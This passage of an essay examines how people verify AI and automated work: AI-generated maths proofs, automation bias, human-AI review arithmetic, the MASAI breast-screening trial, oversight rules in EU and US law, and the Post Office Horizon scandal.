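On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, on 372 unsolved problems. The company supplied Lean proofs for many of them and acknowledged that the others could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Celik and Al-Hashimi's commentary on verification debt mentions later revisions and withdrawals.

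A person can easily overlook a wrong sign on page 40, but a proof assistant catches it at once because the next step no longer follows. Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the manuscript. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 722 manuscripts, one person would need about 28 years to read them all, and no single specialist could do so because they cover many fields.

OpenAI has withheld another proof, which is 1,147 pages long. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is part of another of the Clay Institute's problems. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, and says that before releasing it they "would like to be convinced that it is correct". Until they release it, outsiders cannot check the claim by reading or by machine, so they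 are in the same position as Simon's colleagues.

Three days later, mathematicians meeting at the Royal Society in London criticised the AI companies for flooding the field with almost unreadable papers and for keeping results secret. They argued that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. Buzzard told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between the companies and mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard, told NPR that the point of the Navier–Stokes problem was never only the answer but also "the human understanding behind it".

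The two complaints conflict, since a company that publishes nothing until its papers are readable will keep more results secret. OpenAI said it released the manuscripts to enable further progress in mathematics, and there is a good case for doing so. Outsiders can't find mistakes in a proof they haven't seen, and mathematicians who don't know that a problem is solved may waste years on it. A manuscript clearly marked as unchecked also creates no verification debt until someone relies on it. The Yang–Mills committee is right to want confidence in the proof, but it could get more help by publishing the manuscript as unverified. A formal proof would help most, since the committee's five members can't read 1,147 pages of difficult mathematics any faster than Hales's twelve referees could read 300.

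### Work without a complete specification

All of this depends on having an exact statement to prove. Some work outside mathematics has one. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of the Lean language, describes in the talk *Lean* how an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program. The system proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original. Testing could never establish this, because there are too many possible files.

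But even this specification is incomplete, because two programs that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without making any file smaller. A customer who wanted compression would have to specify how much, for what kinds of files and at what speed. The AI's version had also passed zlib's existing tests, which covered some of what the theorem left out. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* points out that Lean cannot check whether a specification captures what its author meant. Tests of the 737 MAX's software could not check that either.

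Most professional work is much harder to specify than a compression program. A client may want a contract that protects her if the supplier fails. A lawyer can turn part of this into exact rules, such as a refund within 30 days of a missed delivery, and a program could confirm that no two clauses contradict each other. But the client also wants protection against events that neither she nor the lawyer has thought of, and wants the supplier to be willing to sign. A doctor's letter should be accurate and tell a frightened patient enough without telling him too much. No one can write these aims down completely in advance, so no checker can confirm that a contract or a letter achieves them. A person still has to read the document and decide whether it is good enough to use.

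## The person who watches and approves

When nobody can define good work exactly, institutions usually have a person approve it. A doctor confirms a program's diagnosis, or a council officer signs off a program's decision on a benefit claim. The person may approve each decision before it takes effect, or may watch the system run and step in when something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that approving each decision gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, while someone who watches a stream of decisions notices harm to individuals late. Both arrangements assume that the person can tell when the machine is wrong. A senior lawyer can usually tell when a trainee is wrong, but a machine may be better at the job than its supervisor.

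### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about factories and power stations. Operators there had once controlled the process by hand but now mostly watched a computer do it. Engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, yet they asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly.

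Bainbridge concluded that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". The computer can take more measurements into account than a person, and apply more exact rules to them in less time, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor guide to which decisions to accept.

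Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she observed that people can copy figures without taking them in.

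The job is hardest when the computer fails and the operator has to take over. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Skills fade without practice, so someone who has spent years watching may be a beginner again, and the plant is probably behaving strangely when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

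In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Designers could also make the computer work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where this is less efficient. She thought the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators would rarely have to step in.

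Bainbridge's argument is strongest where operators can check the machine's decisions only by thinking them through again themselves. It does not apply to results that can be tested quickly, such as Cole's factors. Some operators also have a separate test, such as a gauge that shows whether the pressure is falling.

### When the tool and the reviewer disagree

Suppose a tool decides whether X-rays show a fracture and is right 99 per cent of the time. A reviewer who looks at the same X-rays is right 90 per cent of the time, and the two make their errors independently. On average, 1,000 X-rays will divide like this:

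| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 891 | 99 |
| **Tool wrong** | 9 | 1 |

The reviewer and the tool disagree about 108 X-rays, and the tool is right about 99 of them (92 per cent). Accuracy falls from 99 to 90 per cent if the reviewer always overrules the tool, and stays at 99 per cent if the reviewer always defers to it, in which case the review adds nothing.

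If the tool is right with probability p and the reviewer with probability q, the odds that the tool is right when they disagree are

[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

which here is 99 ÷ 9, or 11 to 1. To do any good, the reviewer has to overrule selectively. If the reviewer overrules a share a of the tool's 9 mistakes and a share b of its 99 correct answers, the number of right answers is 990 + 9a − 99b. This is more than 990 only if a is more than 11 times b. Perfect selection would raise accuracy to 99.9 per cent, while the worst possible selection would lower it to 89.1, so the reviewer has far more room to do harm than good.

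If the same X-rays are hard for both the tool and the reviewer, the reviewer is even less useful. Suppose the reviewer is still right 90 per cent of the time overall but spots only 5 of the tool's 10 mistakes. They then disagree on 100 X-rays, and the tool is right on 95 of them.

The calculation changes if the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. Suppose the tool detects no fracture, the doctor thinks she sees one, and the odds are 11 to 1 that the tool is right. She then examines the patient's wrist and finds a sign that is 20 times as common with a fracture as without one. The odds are now 20 to 11 that there is a fracture, a probability of about 65 per cent.

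A reviewer can also reduce errors, without getting any better at reading X-rays, by learning where the tool fails. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 X-rays come from an old machine, and the tool gets 8 of these wrong and only 2 of the other 980. If the reviewer replaces the tool's answers on those 20 alone and gets 18 right, total errors fall from 10 to 4.

A person may also have authority to decide the aim, rather than the answer. A program might correctly predict that an operation would give a patient three more months to live, but the patient might prefer to spend their remaining time at home. A doctor who cancels the operation for that reason isn't claiming to predict better than the program, so the reviewer's 90 per cent has no bearing on the decision. The same applies to someone who asks whether the specification is right, as somebody needed to do with the 737 MAX.

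People often overrule good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with advice from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. They were right 76 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 89 per cent of the time if they had accepted the model's advice.

### Students, pilots and a faulty aid

Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on this bias in 1999, with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a computer that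 told them when to press. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and the map were always reliable but the computer was not completely reliable.

Out of 100 events, the computer failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives matching results. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unmentioned events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although their instruments showed that these were wrong.

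Students with the computer did better overall than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7, although people often cite these figures as a case against automation. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the computer was right and lost about 6 on the other 12. If their behavior had stayed the same, the computer would have helped until it was wrong about one event in five. However, this count treats all events as equal, and an engine fire matters far more than a point on a map.

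Professionals make these mistakes too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related test in which pilots received a false engine fire warning on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, arises when other tasks compete for attention, and does not go away with simple practice.

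Radiologists have made both errors, trusting AI too much and too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that their accuracy on mammograms dropped from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another study the paper summarises, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Simply telling reviewers to trust the machine less, or more, is therefore no use, because they need some way to tell which cases call for doubt.

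Reviewers may find it harder to stay vigilant as tools become more accurate. A reviewer who checks 40 items a day will meet an error about every two or three days if the tool is 99 per cent accurate, but only about once every five working weeks if it is 99.9 per cent accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults, and cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that companies have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. In one experiment, recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

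### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores within a group. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

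Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone by 0.54. One team in their sample used the same procedure for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which fits the arithmetic of disagreements.

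The comparison is demanding because an employer often learns which of the two is better only after testing both. The average also changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Most of the AI in these experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts, so one might have expected newer systems to do better.

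*AutoAnalysis*, an update from October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the work, but the update cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

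Another approach is to let a program decide which cases go to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered 68.9 per cent correctly. People correctly answered another 8.9 per cent that the model got wrong, so perfect allocation would have reached 77.8 per cent. Allocating questions according to how confident the model and the people were reached only 69.3 per cent, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. Specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors than these volunteers from an online panel did, but someone would still have had to know which questions to send them.

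How a tool presents its work can affect how well people check it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that sets out an AI agent's assumptions and what the task requires. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports gains in both accuracy and speed. Courts give default judgments when a defendant doesn't respond, and a reviewer has to confirm that the claimant's documents meet a list of requirements. With help from an AI system that gave citations, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked 24 to 34 per cent faster. Citations let reviewers check the system's answers against the documents, which they can do without being more capable than the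 system.

### Fewer human readings in Swedish breast screening

An institution could reduce the role of a person who adds little, but it needs evidence that this is safe. The MASAI trial in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, provided such evidence for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this arrangement or one in which an AI program first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the program's score and its marks on suspicious areas, and they still decided which women to call back.

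Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They still found more cancers, 338 compared with 262. This alone did not show that screening with AI was better, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. A large share of these are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly.

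Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if its rate was no more than 20 per cent higher than the old one's. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, and wrongly called back about the same share of healthy women in both.

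The trial measured how the program and the radiologists did together, including any automation bias, so it did not depend on anyone following the program's reasoning or on assuming that radiologists would correct its mistakes. It justified one reader instead of two for most women, which is a smaller step than having no reader. The proof arrived almost five years after recruitment began in 2021, and it applies to the version of the program that the trial used. The radiologists had learned to read mammograms before they had the program's help, so the trial cannot show how well successors who learn with it would do.

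### Endoscopists without their AI

A study in Poland raised the possibility that skills fade within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI programs can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without the program once they had begun to use it regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before four centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). In the following three months, they did so in 145 of the 648 they performed without AI (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

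The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that they had expected a small effect at most. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. The 648 patients examined without AI may also have differed from the 734 examined with it. The drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, as one would expect if some of those high rates had been partly luck.

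The review found no other study that measured this loss of skill directly, so the Polish result is a reason to test for the loss elsewhere, but not yet to assume it. If the loss is real, its importance depends on what the skill is for. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. But a doctor who uses AI still decides whether a highlighted spot is an adenoma and looks for adenomas the program misses, so she needs the skill to check the program as well as to work without it.

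### Where the next checkers will come from

A trainee may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor may lose. Junior lawyers learn to judge contracts partly by drafting routine ones, and programmers learn to review code by writing it and watching it fail. Catalini and colleagues call the break in this process the *Missing Junior Loop*. If expertise builds up through routine work, a firm that gives that work to machines also stops training people who could later check the machines. Each firm has a reason to let others pay for training, since it can hire experienced staff from a competitor. Bainbridge had much the same worry about later generations of operators.

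The claim is that firms are hiring fewer juniors because of AI, that people who learn with AI become worse at judging the work, and that this will leave too few checkers. There is some evidence for the first part. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers in general. The gap could also have other causes, such as firms having hired too many people a few years earlier.

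An experiment in a Turkish high school gives evidence both that AI can harm learning and that it need not. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports that nearly a thousand students practised mathematics, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and some with a tutor version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers. Practice scores rose by 48 per cent with the chatbot and by 127 per cent with the tutor. In an exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had used neither, while those who had used the tutor did about as well. The problem seems to have been copying answers, which the tutor's design largely avoided. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also learned from a machine, though they were already experts.

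A shortage of checkers would take years to appear, so nobody can yet observe whether there will be one. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior reviewers who each serve for 20 years after ten years of training, so it needs 50 new ones a year. If it starts hiring a fifth fewer trainees today, the number of senior reviewers will stay at 1,000 for ten years and then fall gradually to 800 over the next twenty. Once anyone noticed the decline, training replacements would take another ten years. But 800 might be enough if machines had taken over some of the checking by then, as they have in mathematics.

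Employers can pay for training directly instead of relying on it as a by-product of cheap labour. Airlines pay for simulators so that pilots can practise engine fires that most of them will never see. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice with AI simulations to shorten the time needed to master a field. To produce good checkers, such practice would have to include cases where the AI is wrong, and somebody would have to fund it once the trainees' work no longer covered the cost.

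### Article 14 and the American exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, credit and medicine. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and ignore, override or stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

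Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed its deadlines, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that rank job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

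In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that make recommendations to doctors from needing approval as medical devices. One condition is that the program lets the doctor "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on it. Programs that analyse medical images are never exempt, so the one in the MASAI trial would not qualify.

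The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) last revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The FDA advises developers to explain in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it, how well it did in tests, and which patient information was missing. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to regulate a program merely for giving a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

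The difference between the two laws is clear when nobody can follow how a system reaches its advice. Two hypothetical programs advise whether a patient with pneumonia can go home. One applies a published guideline that gives a point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor can add up the points in a few seconds, so this program could be exempt in the United States. The other is a neural network that weighs 3,000 items from the patient's record. Its developer can describe the training data and the test results, but a doctor still can't see why it recommends sending a particular patient home. She would have to rely mainly on the program, so it should lose the exemption, and its maker would have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective.

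The neural network could satisfy Article 14, which requires that overseers understand what the system can and cannot do. A doctor may know that the network is right 99 per cent of the time and less reliable for pregnant patients, yet be unable to follow the reasoning behind any single recommendation. As the example of the old X-ray machine showed, that kind of knowledge can be very useful. But if she knows only the average, her power to override is as likely to do harm as good. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether patients do better with her in charge, though other requirements in the Act deal with the accuracy of the system itself.

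The American approach is better in one respect, since it counts a doctor as a safeguard only if she can check the advice. Where she can't, it calls for a different kind of verification. Its weakness is that a program's exemption depends on whether doctors can check the advice, not on whether they do. A doctor with two minutes per patient may accept the guideline program's answer without adding up the points, and because the program is exempt, the FDA will not have reviewed it beforehand.

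### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that most people cannot do what the policies ask. They fail to recognise the algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it they often make the decision worse. Explanations and instructions to use judgement have not reliably fixed this. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say.

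Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence and still want a person involved. Averages are a poor guide to unusual cases, such as a claimant whose benefits stop because two people share a name. An official who telephones the claimant has information from outside the system and may correct the mistake in five minutes. The reviewers of default judgments also show that people can check better with suitable help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the problem as organisational. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and not be penalised in their careers for slowing the work down.

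These are sensible conditions, but a policy can list them all without anyone finding out whether the reviewers catch mistakes. Green would require the agency to show beforehand that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed, with evidence from experiments, and then to submit the plan to public review. The MASAI trial was close to the experimental part of this. Many agencies could run a smaller test with planted errors, comparing how the officials and the algorithm perform separately and together.

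Such a test might show that officials should overrule the algorithm more often, only in certain cases, or not at all. It would also address Green's complaint about blame. When an algorithm fails, an oversight rule makes it easy to blame the official who approved the decision, even if she had two minutes to review it and no way to tell it was wrong.

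## Who answers for work that nobody has fully checked

An official who signs off an algorithm's decision may have to answer for it, even if she could not tell that it was wrong. *Responsibility*, in this sense, is the duty to answer for a result by explaining it, correcting it, paying for the damage or accepting a punishment. Making someone responsible for a result doesn't establish that it is correct.

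Responsibility can still lead people to verify things. A landlord who has to answer for the wiring in his flats may know nothing about electricity, but he can pay an electrician to test it and keep a flat empty until it passes. If the law made his tenant answer for the wiring instead, while he kept the fuse box locked, she would have to pay for any fire damage even though she could neither test the wiring nor repair it.

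### Responsible charge

American engineers who use software are roughly in the landlord's position. Plans for a bridge or a public building generally need the seal of a licensed engineer, who may seal only work done under her *responsible charge*. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying defines this as "direct control and personal supervision." Colleagues may draw the plans and a program may calculate the forces, but the engineer must take part in decisions as the design develops, approve the assumptions, and have the power to change the result. She must also be competent in that type of work and able to defend the design to another engineer. States generally forbid *plan stamping*, which means sealing a finished design she did not supervise.

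Using software does not reduce the duty. Florida's rules, for example, make engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. An engineer can't read all the code of a commercial design program, and its maker probably wouldn't let her, but she answers for the building and can check that in other ways. Her task is therefore not impossible in the way Bainbridge described.

Suppose a beam rests on a support at each end, 8 metres apart, and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, is

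wL² ÷ 8 = 20 × 8² ÷ 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres

where w is the load per metre and L the span. If the program reports 107, something is wrong. A likely cause is that somebody told the program that the ends are rigidly fixed, in which case the formula is wL² ÷ 12. The program has then done the right calculation for the wrong beam, and the engineer can discover this without seeing any code.

If she can't find such a check, she can choose a simpler design, consult a specialist or refuse to seal the plans. An engineer who argues that she could not check the program is therefore admitting that she sealed a design without knowing whether it was sound. The seal doesn't guarantee the design, since a rough estimate catches only large errors and engineers are generally liable only if they took less care than a competent colleague would have.

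The duty also covers changes that other people make. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. The original drawings hung both walkways from the same long rods, so each walkway's connections held up only that walkway. The steel fabricator proposed shorter rods and hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper connections. Under responsible charge, checking this change was the engineers' job, but they approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating its effect, and nobody else checked it. They later argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but Missouri revoked the licences of two of them, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1988.

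### Section 69 and the Post Office

Britain's sub-postmasters were in the tenant's position. They were self-employed and ran most of the country's post offices, often from a counter in their own shop. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

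A fault that came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015 shows how Horizon could create a false debt. A sub-postmistress tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen seemed to freeze, so she kept pressing the key. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, as £32,000 in total, and so showed a shortfall of £24,000. Someone who hadn't connected the shortfall with the frozen screen would have seen only that money appeared to be missing.

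Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule. Parliament did so in 1999, and the repeal took effect the next year. Courts then relied on an older presumption. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the Commission's version, in which a court assumes that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless someone produces evidence that they were not. The Commission made clear that "mechanical instruments" included computers.

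According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Commission had accepted the fallacy that most computer errors are either obvious to the user or the user's own mistakes. This is a reasonable assumption about a till that prints gibberish, but not about a program that counts a delivery four times without showing any sign of error. The journal also reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal in its response to the Commission's consultation.

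The Post Office investigated shortfalls itself and brought its own prosecutions. Solicitors Journal counts over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, almost one a week. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 prosecutions, which seems to include cases that other prosecutors brought. Many sub-postmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting, and many lost everything.

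### Who could look inside Horizon

The presumption was not absolute. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant could show that the software might not have been working correctly, the side relying on it had to prove that it was. In practice, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence a defendant needed to show this. The public inquiry into the scandal heard that the Post Office knew of faults that a sub-postmaster could not have seen and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an article by a member of the House of Lords, notes that defendants could only point to the shortfalls, which the prosecution was already offering as proof of theft.

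Civil courts could treat subpostmasters just as harshly. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, repeatedly telephoned the Horizon helpline about shortfalls that came to about £25,000. The Post Office sued him. In 2007 the High Court held that because he had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to the Fujitsu records he needed to check Horizon's figures, so he lost. The court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

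The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust", and most of its calculations probably were correct, but a particular shortfall could still be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, making 144,000 balances a year. If the software wrongly creates a large shortfall in one balance out of 10,000, it is right 99.99 per cent of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If another 30 sub-postmasters a year really steal, about a third of the 44 people under suspicion are innocent, and a court that presumes the computer was working treats them the same way as the thieves.

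In 2019, nearly twenty years after the prosecutions began, a group of 555 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates took the Post Office to the High Court. That December, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that its bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. He compared the Post Office's case to maintaining that the earth is flat. Marshall notes in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice* that this was the first time the Post Office had been made to prove that Horizon worked.

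In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Reviewing hundreds more one at a time would have taken years, and some of those convicted were old or ill. Parliament therefore quashed most of the rest at once with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear a few people who had stolen. So much evidence was missing, or had been unreliable from the start, that nobody could reliably tell the guilty from the innocent.

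### Alternatives to the presumption

Section 69 was weaker than it sounds, so its repeal may not explain all this. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working. A Post Office manager might have given similar evidence about Horizon. The Post Office also prosecuted people on the basis of Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon, while section 69 was still in force. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of House of Lords proceedings, Lord Beamish described Capture as wrong and said that the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing it.

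According to Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024), nobody seems to have invoked the presumption in the Horizon cases, although it still affected them. The Ministry of Justice has also warned that a new rule of evidence would not stop a prosecutor from hiding what it knows. I think these points show that section 69 would not have been enough, but they don't justify what replaced it. A defendant who could demand proof that Horizon worked would at least have had a reason to ask for the records of its faults.

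Some of the specialists who doubted claims of extreme software reliability, including Ladkin, Littlewood and Martyn Thomas, have also written against the legal presumption that computers are reliable. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed a two-stage process. A party that relies on a computer would first have to disclose the system's known faults and explain how it manages them. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those records raised a doubt. Disclosure would usually take little effort, because any competent organisation already keeps a list of faults. One contributor to the proposal argues in Computer Weekly that companies must be ready to prove that they control their own computers.

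The government has moved slowly. In July 2020, seven months after Fraser's ruling, a justice minister declined to review the presumption because it "has wide application", as Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2020) records. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover software-generated output, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, because it worried that a broader rule would slow common prosecutions, such as those for driving offences. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, recommended moving the burden of proof to the prosecution, partly because a defendant cannot easily challenge a system whose workings nobody can see.

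In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Under the amendment, such evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable, so most speeding cases would have gone ahead as before. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it after discussions with the minister. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said he understood that the minister meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, but that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The minister had written to him that France, Germany and India all require more proof, and Arbuthnot noted that their courts had not ground to a halt. As of that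 debate, the review had produced a prospect of better procedure but no change to the presumption. Baroness Kidron asked how, under any new process, a defendant without access to a system could show that it had gone wrong.

Few of those who relied on Horizon have had to answer for it personally. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that in June 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred a former general counsel of the Post Office to a disciplinary tribunal. The allegation concerns a failure to co-operate with the public inquiry, not the prosecutions. Police were still investigating the wider scandal. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the sub-postmasters in court.

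### Lawyers who file invented cases

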